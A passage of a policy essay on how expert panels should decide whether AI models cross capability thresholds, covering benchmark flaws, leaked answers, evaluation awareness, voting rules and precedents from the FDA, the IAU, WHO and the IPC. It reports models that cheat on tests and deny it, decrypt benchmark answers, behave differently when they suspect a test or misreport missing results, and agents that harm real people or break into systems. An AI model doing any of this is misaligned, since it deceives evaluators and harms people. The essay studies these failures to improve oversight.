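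| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap between set-ups remains large when the effort setting is the same, at 36 points for maximum effort and 80 points for low effort. In the standard set-up, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. A rule that set the threshold at 80% without specifying the set-up would have led to opposite rulings on the same model.

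ARC Prize regards the two set-ups as measuring different things and will now publish both scores. The standard set-up allows fair comparisons between companies. For a safety threshold, the higher score should usually count, because a criminal or a hostile government would use whatever set-up worked best.

Refusals can hide ability too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI of Claude Fable 5. When the model refused a question, Vals AI passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Tested this way, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The first score includes answers from another model and the second treats refusals as inability, so neither quite measures Fable 5's own ability. A panel concerned with weapons would need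 a score from a version of Fable 5 that doesn't refuse.

Published scores can also change. The Next Web reported that OpenAI revised five of its figures after Astra's launch. A ruling should therefore state which version of each result the expert body relied on.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Even with a fixed set-up, the test itself may be flawed. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well models fix real software. It has 500 problems from public projects, and three engineers checked each one before its release in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

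OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full set. Some graders required details that the problem never mentioned, such as the exact name of a new function, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If no one can solve the faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

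The second problem instead raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to draw out details of the tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks, so they had seen those tasks in training.

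OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers, five to a task, found faults in 249. Models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score above 70% means that models passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because some graders accept incomplete fixes.

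These were two of the best-known tests in the field, so the trouble is probably common. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviews benchmarks, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a further batch, one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

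### Good scores and real work

Even a sound benchmark may not measure the ability a law is concerned with. Epoch AI examined this by testing models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 version of the test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that people graded the results against the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

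An automatic grader would miss many of the failures. In a small experiment, Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models under study.

In November, newer versions of the two leading models roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% on the work tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee.

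The exact gap deserves some caution because it comes from a simple average of 11 tasks, all from one small employer, and one task going from 50% to 100% adds 4.5 points. Epoch also removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the average understates how much of the work AI can do. But the general pattern appears elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that human judges thought Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out.

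A panel that relied on benchmarks might declare too early that AI could replace researchers. If it relied on average performance at work, it might make the opposite mistake and overlook a model that does most jobs badly but one dangerous job very well.

### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their behaviour in tests a poorer guide to their behaviour elsewhere. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so testers may not always be able to read a model's suspicions. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese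 models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

A model may suspect a test and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't measure how far the results are off. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 measured more narrowly how often awareness of a test shaped an actual choice. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness had shaped a choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A panel would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a result.

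Evaluators can measure the effect by changing what the model believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, cheating fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

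*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The right purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the line about measuring "agent behaviour" also hints at the purpose.

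Both studies concern how models choose to behave, whereas a capability threshold concerns what they can do. The danger in testing capability is that a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. None of these studies caught a model hiding a dangerous skill, but a standard of proof that depends on models trying their best would be unreliable.

Test results can also overstate a model's capability, because models sometimes cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, during a test of finding obscure facts online, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Someone therefore has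 to review how a model passed a test before the pass counts as evidence.

### What direct evidence costs

Some thresholds depend on what people can do with a model's help. A controlled trial, in which some people get the model and others don't, measures this directly. Nobody can run such a trial with real weapons, so researchers use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the largest such trials. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat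 better on four of the five tasks. For instance, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, though chance could explain that difference.

Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling of a novice's chances, this result would neither prove a crossing nor rule one out, so the decision would depend on the burden of proof. A body that required proof of a crossing would not declare one, but a body that required a doubling to be ruled out would declare a crossing.

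A bigger trial would narrow the range. By the usual formula, it would need around 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. They would all need laboratory space, supervision and weeks of time. Trials are also slow. The results of this one came out in February 2026 and applied to models from summer 2025.

Realistic hacking tests can also put real people at risk. AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and rethinking how it designs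 the tests. Testing without internet access would have been safer, but a failure would then have been much weaker evidence about what the model could do for an attacker.

### What each kind of evidence can support

No single kind of evidence is best for every threshold, and a success and a failure rarely carry equal weight.

| Evidence | What a success supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
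| Benchmark | The model can probably do tasks of this type, if the answers hadn't leaked | Little, unless the testers worked hard to bring out its best |
| Expert red-teaming (specialists trying to get the model to do harm) | The model can do this at least once, with that much expert help | These specialists didn't manage it in the time they had |
| Controlled trial | Access to the model changes what people of this kind achieve | An upper limit on the effect, if the trial was large enough |
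| Observed use | The ability exists outside the laboratory | Little, because misuse can go unnoticed |

Which row matters most depends on how the threshold is worded. If the threshold is that a model can attack a system "without human help", a break-in during red-teaming counts only if the specialists didn't do the hard part. If the threshold is that a model helps novices, a trial is the natural evidence, and a high score on a biology exam is indirect evidence.

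Observed use can settle whether an AI has a capability when tests leave the question open. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, no benchmark was needed to show that they could. But an expert body that always waited for this kind of proof would declare a crossing only after someone had been harmed.

### An evidence file for AI

Geologists report secondary markers mainly so that people can find a boundary where the primary marker is absent. An AI panel could also report secondary tests, in its case because tests with different weaknesses are unlikely to all be wrong at once.

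In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the test flagged 80 that had crossed and 180 that hadn't, so a flagged model had a 31% chance of having crossed. A second test with the same error rates but unrelated flaws would flag 64 of the first group and 36 of the second, so a model that both tests flagged would have a 64% chance. If both tests took their questions from the same leaked collection, the second might flag the same 260 models again, and the chance would stay at 31%. Three coding benchmarks built from public software projects are therefore much weaker evidence than one of them plus a red-team exercise and a trial.

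A file modelled on a geological proposal might contain:

- the exact wording of the threshold, and the exact model and set-up that the ruling covers
- the primary test, why the panel chose it, and what score would count as a crossing
- at least two secondary results of different kinds, with a note of any flaw they could share
- what the testers did to bring out the model's best, including how they dealt with refusals, and what they had no time to try
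- checks for leaked answers, cheating and awareness of the test, with an estimate of how far each could have moved the result
- how people do on the same tasks, so that a score means something
- the methods the testers left out, and any result that points the other way
- the panel's probability that the model has crossed, and the probability at which it would declare

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They would also give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors, but not let them influence the conclusions. Boards and regulators could see the full report, and the public could see a redacted version.

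The last item on the list is probably the hardest to get. Experts dislike putting a number on this kind of judgement, and the number will be rough. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether a panel that declined to declare a crossing thought one was unlikely, or thought it fairly likely but wanted more proof.

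## Who should vote and by what rule

Experts on a panel may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the panel needs a way to reach one ruling. People also disagree about who should sit on the panel and how many members must vote yes. A narrow panel of specialists understands the tests better, while a broad one knows about more things and is harder for one school of thought to dominate. A simple majority treats yes and no alike, whereas a supermajority, such as the 60% used in geology, makes it harder to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

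### The arithmetic for twenty voters

Suppose each of 20 members is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model has crossed, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the model has crossed, the chance that exactly *k* of them vote yes is

C(20, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 20. Adding up the results for 11 or more votes gives the chance that a simple majority declares the crossing. A 60% rule needs 12 or more. If the model hasn't crossed, a yes-vote is a mistake, so 0.7 and 0.3 change places.

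| Each member is right | Votes needed | True crossing declared | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 11 | 95% | 1.7% |
| 70% of the time | 12 | 89% | 0.5% |
| 60% of the time | 11 | 76% | 12.8% |
| 60% of the time | 12 | 60% | 5.7% |

The two rules give different rulings only when exactly 11 members vote yes. If the threshold has been crossed, this happens 6.5% of the time when each member is right 70% of the time, and 16% of the time when each is right 60% of the time. Requiring the extra vote thus causes more misses when members are less reliable.

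Under a 60% rule, a motion with eleven supporters and nine opponents fails, so the rule favors whatever applies when no motion passes. In geology that is the existing time scale, which people have good reason to keep stable. In AI it depends on the wording of the motion. If the panel votes on whether the model *has* crossed the threshold, a failed motion leaves the developer free to carry on. Under a rule-out standard, the panel would vote on whether the model has *not* crossed, and the duties would apply unless that motion passed. The same 20 members, each right 70% of the time, would wrongly clear 0.5% of the models that had crossed but keep 11% of those that had not under restriction. Reversing the motion changes the results more than raising the requirement from 11 votes to 12.

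The best number of yes votes to require depends on how bad a missed crossing would be compared with a false alarm. Each yes vote in excess of the no votes multiplies the odds of a crossing by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the chance of a crossing starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a 12–8 vote raises it to about 77%, while an 11–9 vote raises it only to 38%. The three people in the previous section, who agreed on the evidence but not on how bad a miss would be, would therefore want three different voting rules.

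| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best number of yes-votes to require |
|---|---|
| The same | 12 of 20 |
| 9 times as high | 10 or 11 of 20 (equally good) |
| 99 times as high | 9 of 20 |

Geology's 60% voting threshold suits someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad. The last row follows from the same formula, even though it lets a minority declare a crossing. The formula works only if members vote on what the evidence shows. If a member votes yes because a miss would be terrible, they have already allowed for that harm, and a low voting threshold would count it twice.

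### When experts share their mistakes

Experts' mistakes are correlated. Many experts will have trained in the same few places, and all of them may be reading the same test report. Suppose the 20 members fall into five groups of four, and each group votes together and is right 70% of the time, independently of the other groups. Any three groups have 12 votes, which is enough under both a simple majority and the 60% rule, so the supermajority would give no extra protection against false alarms. Under either rule, the panel would declare a crossing in 84% of cases where one had happened and in 16% of cases where none had. If all 20 members made mistakes independently, the false alarm rate under the 60% rule would be about 0.5%.

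A close vote is weak evidence even when panel members err independently. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but an 8–6 majority is right only 84.5% of the time, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand. A panel should therefore publish the margin along with the ruling.

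The theorem in that title is the usual argument for a broad panel. Under it, a majority becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided the members are independent and each is right more than half the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that this amounts to advising that a committee be as large as the budget allows. But five specialists who were each right 80% of the time, deciding by simple majority, would declare 94% of true crossings, almost as many as the twenty at 70%, though with a higher false alarm rate of 5.8%. They would catch far more true crossings than twenty people at 60%, with far fewer false alarms.

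*More, better or different?* also argues that the theorem leaves out time, because members can become more competent between joining a committee and voting. That favours a standing panel with a few weeks to study each case. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models a further drawback of size that the theorem leaves out. One vote rarely decides the result in a large committee, so members who also want their own vote to be right can reasonably put that ahead of getting the committee's decision right. The committee then makes poorer use of what its members know.

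Extra members help if they bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. Ten more specialists from the same two laboratories would add little to an AI panel, but a statistician, a network defender and someone who has run laboratory trials might add a lot.

### The vote on Pluto

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) put the definition of a planet to a very broad vote of its members in Prague on 24 August 2006. *Inside the planet definition process* (The Space Review, 2006) reports that a group of 19 planetary researchers had deadlocked and offered three possible definitions. The IAU's executive then appointed a committee of seven, which quickly and unanimously agreed that a planet is any body massive enough to pull itself into a round shape, unless it orbits a much larger planet. That would have given the solar system twelve planets, with more to come.

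The IAU normally publishes resolutions months before an assembly. This time the executive feared a flood of emails, so it kept the draft secret until eight days before the vote. The astronomers in Prague disliked the draft. In a straw poll two days after its release, at least 60% preferred a rival text that defined a planet as by far the largest object in its neighbourhood, and a second straw poll also went against the executive. On the morning of the vote, the executive produced a new version, split into four parts so members could vote on each. The new version required a planet to have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

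Only the roughly 420 IAU members in the room could vote, out of almost 10,000. In a radio report from the meeting (WAER, 2006), the astronomer Michael Rowan-Robinson warned that leaving without a decision would be disastrous and make astronomers look like "complete idiots". According to the IAU (2006), the definition of a planet passed by such a large margin that officials didn't count the votes. A motion to add the word "classical", which would have kept Pluto as a lesser kind of planet, got 91 votes and clearly lost. A motion recognising Pluto as the prototype of a new category passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. A proposed name for that category failed by 183 votes to 186.

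Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, said he was embarrassed for astronomy and objected in *Pluto Demoted* that less than 5% of the world's astronomers had voted on the definition of a planet. About 300 scientists, nearly all American, signed a petition refusing to use it. One signer, an IAU member, told The Space Review that he had been too ill to travel and could not vote from home.

These complaints are fair. A 60% quorum, as in geology, would have required almost 6,000 votes, and the people who stay until the last afternoon of a conference are not a random sample. But the voters had spent a week hearing the arguments, which according to The Space Review is a better basis for a decision than an email campaign. The result was also hardly in doubt, since the definition got an estimated 90% of the votes in the room. The haste did more harm to the wording than to the result, because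 nobody had time to settle what "cleared" means.

A broad vote made sense in Prague because the question was about convention, and people who will use a word have a good claim to help define it. The same reasoning would support wide consultation on where to set an AI capability threshold. It gives much less support to a mass vote on whether a particular model has crossed one, because most voters would not have studied the evidence.

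### How often an agency follows its experts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides the best data on experts voting about facts. When a decision on a drug is difficult, the agency can call a committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The agency doesn't have to follow the vote.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with a later FDA action, the agency acted in line with 262, or 88%. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that the experts supported and a third of those they voted against. That looks like a bias towards approval, though much of it may reflect new evidence. The median time to approval was more than 700 days after a no vote, compared with 74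 days after a yes vote. One year after the vote, the FDA had followed positive and negative votes about equally often.

High agreement between the votes and the FDA's decisions doesn't prove that the votes changed anything. Daval and colleagues note that the experts may be predicting what the agency was going to do, or the agency may organise the committee to get the answer it wants. The FDA has also consulted its committees less often, with 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the agency went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend in disagreement. The small number of meetings is more worrying, because an agency that can choose whether to consult can avoid an unwelcome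 vote. A law that sets up an AI panel should specify which test results oblige the panel to meet.

### Voting in turn and voting together

Until 2007, members of FDA committees voted one after another and gave their reasons as they voted. Since then, they have voted simultaneously and explained their votes afterwards. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* uses transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 to show that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings.

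Unanimity probably fell partly because late voters could no longer copy early ones. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that about half of the experts would vote against their own judgement if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of votes cast in turn went against the voter's own judgement for this reason. But more than half of the fall in unanimity seems to come from the discussions. After the change, members covered a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. Since they could no longer wait to see how their colleagues voted, they had more reason to find out beforehand what those colleagues knew.

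Their advice may have improved too. Of the drugs the committees recommended and the FDA approved, companies or regulators later withdrew 6 of 70 under the old system and 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs that went on sale without the FDA's strongest safety warning, 14 of 43 later needed one under the old system and 6 of 68 under the new one. The fall in later warnings remained after adjusting for newer drugs' shorter time on the market, but the fall in withdrawals was too small to rule out chance. All the committees switched systems at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years.

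An older study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, doesn't fit the copying explanation. It examined divided votes on one medical device panel from 1997 to 2005 and found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. If they had mostly copied the majority, they should have been in the minority less often. The study covered only one panel and left out unanimous votes, in which copying would be strongest. Still, it suggests that an AI panel should vary the speaking order as well as collect votes simultaneously.

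### Money and votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only financial ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on that company's advisory boards, but not on a competitor's, had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties voted yes half the time, these two groups would vote yes about 60% and 83% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

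Other studies found a weaker link. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak link between ties and votes for approval on the FDA's own narrow measure, and the opposite on a broader one. Expertise mattered more in both cases. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the consumer group Public Citizen analyzed 221 meetings, found a weak relationship, and concluded that excluding members with ties would not have changed any outcomes.

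We can learn little from averages of this kind about a panel on which many members share an interest. In July 2026, an FDA committee considered whether specialist pharmacies should be allowed to make certain peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject hoping for more energy or better sleep. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, reports that the committee backed the first peptide by eight votes to six, with one abstention, against the advice of the FDA's staff. The yes-votes came largely from members who represent or advise telehealth companies, which stand to gain from wider use.

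If "largely" means at least five of the eight, and only those members had stood aside, the motion would have lost by 3–6 or worse. The motion would also have failed under a 60% rule, since eight out of fourteen is 57%. But a supermajority is a poor substitute for recusal, because two more members with the same interest would have been enough to pass the motion under that rule.

### Settling who may vote

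Term limits bring in new people and stop a small circle from controlling a subject for decades, but they also remove experience from a field where it is scarce. The FDA fills many of its seats for a single meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary. Temporary appointments bring in the right specialists, but Newham and Midjord found temporary members more prone to following others. Such appointments also let whoever appoints the members influence the result. According to STAT's *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, the White House must now approve new committee members, whom career staff used to choose.

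The dispute over the term limits of eleven Anthropocene voters showed why a panel should check term limits before the ballot. When the FDA waives its rules on financial conflicts, it must disclose the waiver, the size of the interest and the reason for allowing it at least 15 days before the meeting. An AI panel could publish its list of voters by the same deadline and refuse later challenges unless they rest on facts that someone had hidden.

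Recusal is hard to apply because the people with ties often know the most. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* found that committees with more declared interests discussed a wider range of information. The FDA seldom excludes anyone. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), counted 15 recusals and one financial waiver among 496 invitations to meetings about opioids. The FDA withdrew its published criteria for judging financial conflicts in 2019 and has not replaced them, so outsiders can't tell whether 15 was too few.

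One compromise is to let specialists with ties give evidence but not vote, as the FDA does with guest speakers. At the same meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers declared financial interests. Recusal rules should cover every voter, including those who represent the public. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these members' ties than to those of its scientists.

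### Casting and counting the votes

Secret votes protect members from employers, governments and companies that might later hire them. Published votes let outsiders look for patterns, as reporters did with the peptides. A panel can get some of both benefits by keeping votes secret until the ballot closes and then publishing them with names. This won't protect a member who fears losing a future job, but outsiders need to be able to check a panel that can restrict a valuable product. If members face serious threats, the panel could publish the reasons and totals without names.

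Members should explain their votes in writing, although this takes time and they may write defensively. Written reasons show whether people who voted the same way did so for the same reasons. Six members might vote no because the model failed the test and five because they thought the test was poor, and the developer and the public ought to know that. One page from each member would be enough, giving the probability that the threshold has been crossed and the evidence that most influenced their vote.

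How abstentions are counted can decide a close vote. The motion on Pluto's category got 60.2% of the yes and no votes, but only 57.7% if abstentions are included in the total, as geology's rules, read literally, would require. Under a 60% rule, it would have passed only if abstentions were excluded. Including them prevents a few enthusiasts from passing a motion while everyone else is unsure. But it also gives an abstention the same effect as a no vote, which under a rule-out standard would mean extra restrictions. It seems better to count abstentions only towards the quorum, and to require more testing if, say, a third of the members abstain.

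Ties are uncommon, but a panel has to plan for them. Daval and colleagues found five tied votes, and the FDA went on to approve four of the drugs. If 20 independent members vote on a model that has crossed the threshold, the chance of a 10–10 split is 3% if each member is right 70% of the time and 12% if each is right 60% of the time. An odd number of seats prevents ties unless someone abstains or stands aside. A casting vote for the chair is quick, but it gives one person the decision in the cases where the panel knows least. The World Health Organization lets its Director-General overrule a split committee, which at least makes a named official responsible. A third option is for a tie to trigger temporary restrictions while testers gather more evidence.

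### Revising a proposal and appealing a ruling

The astronomers in Prague rejected a bad draft and got one that most of them could support, which would have been impossible if their only choice had been yes or no. An AI panel should likewise be able to narrow a proposed finding, for example from "this model can attack any bank" to "this model can attack banks that run a certain kind of software". Revisions should stop some days before the vote, because a text released on the day of the vote is likely to contain vague wording, such as "cleared" in the astronomers' definition of a planet.

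Letting a developer ask for another vote later is riskier. Between 2010 and 2021, FDA committees voted a second time on eight drugs. Six had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. New trial results can justify a different result. But suppose a model really has crossed the threshold, and a panel of 20 under the 60% rule has an 11% chance of missing it. If the developer could demand a new vote after every declaration, and each vote were independent, the chance of at least one miss in three votes would be 30%. A repeat vote should therefore require evidence that the panel did not have before.

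Appeals should be heard by people who took no part in the decision. In geology, the executive of the International Commission on Stratigraphy confirms a subcommission's voters and also investigates complaints about conduct. The commission's Statutes allow a separate committee, usually of three people, to oversee procedure or voting. But the executive or the subcommission's officers appoint that committee, so it would not look independent in a dispute about either of them.

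An appeal body would need less time and fewer experts if it considered only whether the panel followed its rules: whether every voter was eligible, whether anyone hid a conflict of interest, and whether the members saw all the evidence that the panel's officials had. Three people with experience of courts, audits or statistics could judge that without being able to test a model. They should be able to cancel a ruling and order a new vote, but not to replace the ruling with their own opinion of the model. The developer's duties should stay in force until the appeal body has ruled, because every developer would appeal if that were enough to suspend them.

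## How fast a ruling must come and what should follow from it

Even a panel that follows every voting rule can rule too late to prevent harm, or find that nobody acts on its ruling. Supporters of formal declarations disagree about what should follow one. Some want a declaration to trigger duties automatically, as classification does under the EU's AI Act. Others want experts to state the finding and leave the response to governments, as the United Nations panel on AI does.

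If duties follow automatically from a ruling, developers can plan ahead and cannot bargain over the duties once a valuable product is at stake. The argument for deciding the duties separately is that experts qualified to judge whether a model can break into banks have no special insight into how much lost business a security rule is worth. Separation might also protect the ruling, since people have less reason to pressure experts whose ruling changes nothing by itself.

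Bodies that rule on disease emergencies, famines and recessions have faced the same choice, and each has settled it differently.

### Disease emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a formal alarm called a public health emergency of international concern. It is defined qualitatively, as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one, with advice from a committee of outside experts. After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and surveillance, but countries can decline to follow them.

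The committee first met about COVID-19 on 22 January 2020. According to WHO (2020), its members were divided and advised that the outbreak was not yet an emergency. The Director-General asked them to meet again the next day, when China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and they reached the same conclusion. Several members thought it was too early for a declaration of such a "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

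A week later the committee changed its advice, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) reports 7,711 confirmed cases in China by then and 83 in 18 other countries. China's confirmed cases had risen about 14-fold in seven days, though some of that rise was probably due to delayed detection of earlier infections.

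Nobody can say how much an alarm on 23 January would have changed, because countries were free to ignore it. But some members objected that an alarm was "restrictive", which suggests they were weighing its consequences when their job was to advise on whether the outbreak met the definition. An AI panel would face the same temptation if its declarations brought heavy duties.

The committee was slower over mpox, then called monkeypox. On 23 June 2022 it advised against declaring an emergency, and WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed. Four weeks later the members met for seven hours and split again, with nine against a declaration and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency anyway on 23 July. The committee had supported all six earlier declarations.

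In a speech that day (WHO (2022)), Tedros said countries had reported 3,040 cases by the June meeting. By 20 July the total was 14,533, almost five times as many. The committee's report, WHO (2022), dates the 3,040 cases to the beginning of May, which would make the growth much slower. June is more plausible, since WHO began issuing alerts about the outbreak only on 11 May.

Epidemiologists widely criticised the June decision, according to Science's *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*. The health-law scholar Lawrence Gostin called the July split "baffling" because he thought the outbreak clearly met every criterion. Letting the Director-General overrule the committee ended the delay, but the same power would let a more cautious Director-General ignore a committee that recommended declaring an emergency.

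### A second level of alarm

WHO's member states amended the rules in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, 2026). The Director-General must now decide first whether an outbreak is an international emergency and then whether it is also a "pandemic emergency". Under the text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), a pandemic emergency involves a communicable disease that spreads widely in several countries, exceeds what their health systems can handle, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and calls for rapid international action. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the Director-General can act before health systems are overwhelmed.

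Think Global Health explains the new level as a response to COVID-19, when the rules did not define a pandemic and WHO and its members were slow to act. But the new level sits above the old alarm, and the committee in 2020 had asked for one below it. Committee members could now be more willing to recommend the old alarm because it is no longer the highest and may seem less drastic, but the first decision is still yes or no.

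The United States formally rejected the amendments, and South Centre (2025) reports that a few other countries did too, mainly to protect their sovereignty over health policy. An international AI panel could face the same reaction if its rulings imposed duties on countries.

### Famines

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a partnership of 21 agencies that ranks food crises in five phases. The fifth and worst is famine. IPC (2024) sets three thresholds for classifying an area as being in famine:

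- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The IPC classifies famine at two grades of certainty. Famine "with solid evidence" requires clear evidence that conditions have passed all three thresholds. Famine "with reasonable evidence" requires clear evidence for two of them and a reasonable judgement that conditions have probably passed the third. A Famine Review Committee of independent experts checks any finding of famine before the IPC publishes it.

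The IPC says it classifies famines but doesn't declare them, because governments and international agencies normally do that. It also concedes that a declaration comes after many people have already died. It therefore publishes projections of the most likely course of events, and separately warns of a "risk of famine" when a worse outcome is still realistic.

### The finding on Gaza

On 4 August 2025 the IPC called in its Famine Review Committee because IPC analysts could not agree on how to classify the north of the Gaza Strip. The committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) appeared 18 days later. It found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and projected famine in two more governorates by the end of September. The committee judged conditions in neighbouring North Gaza to be similar or worse, but did not classify it because there was too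 little evidence about the people still there.

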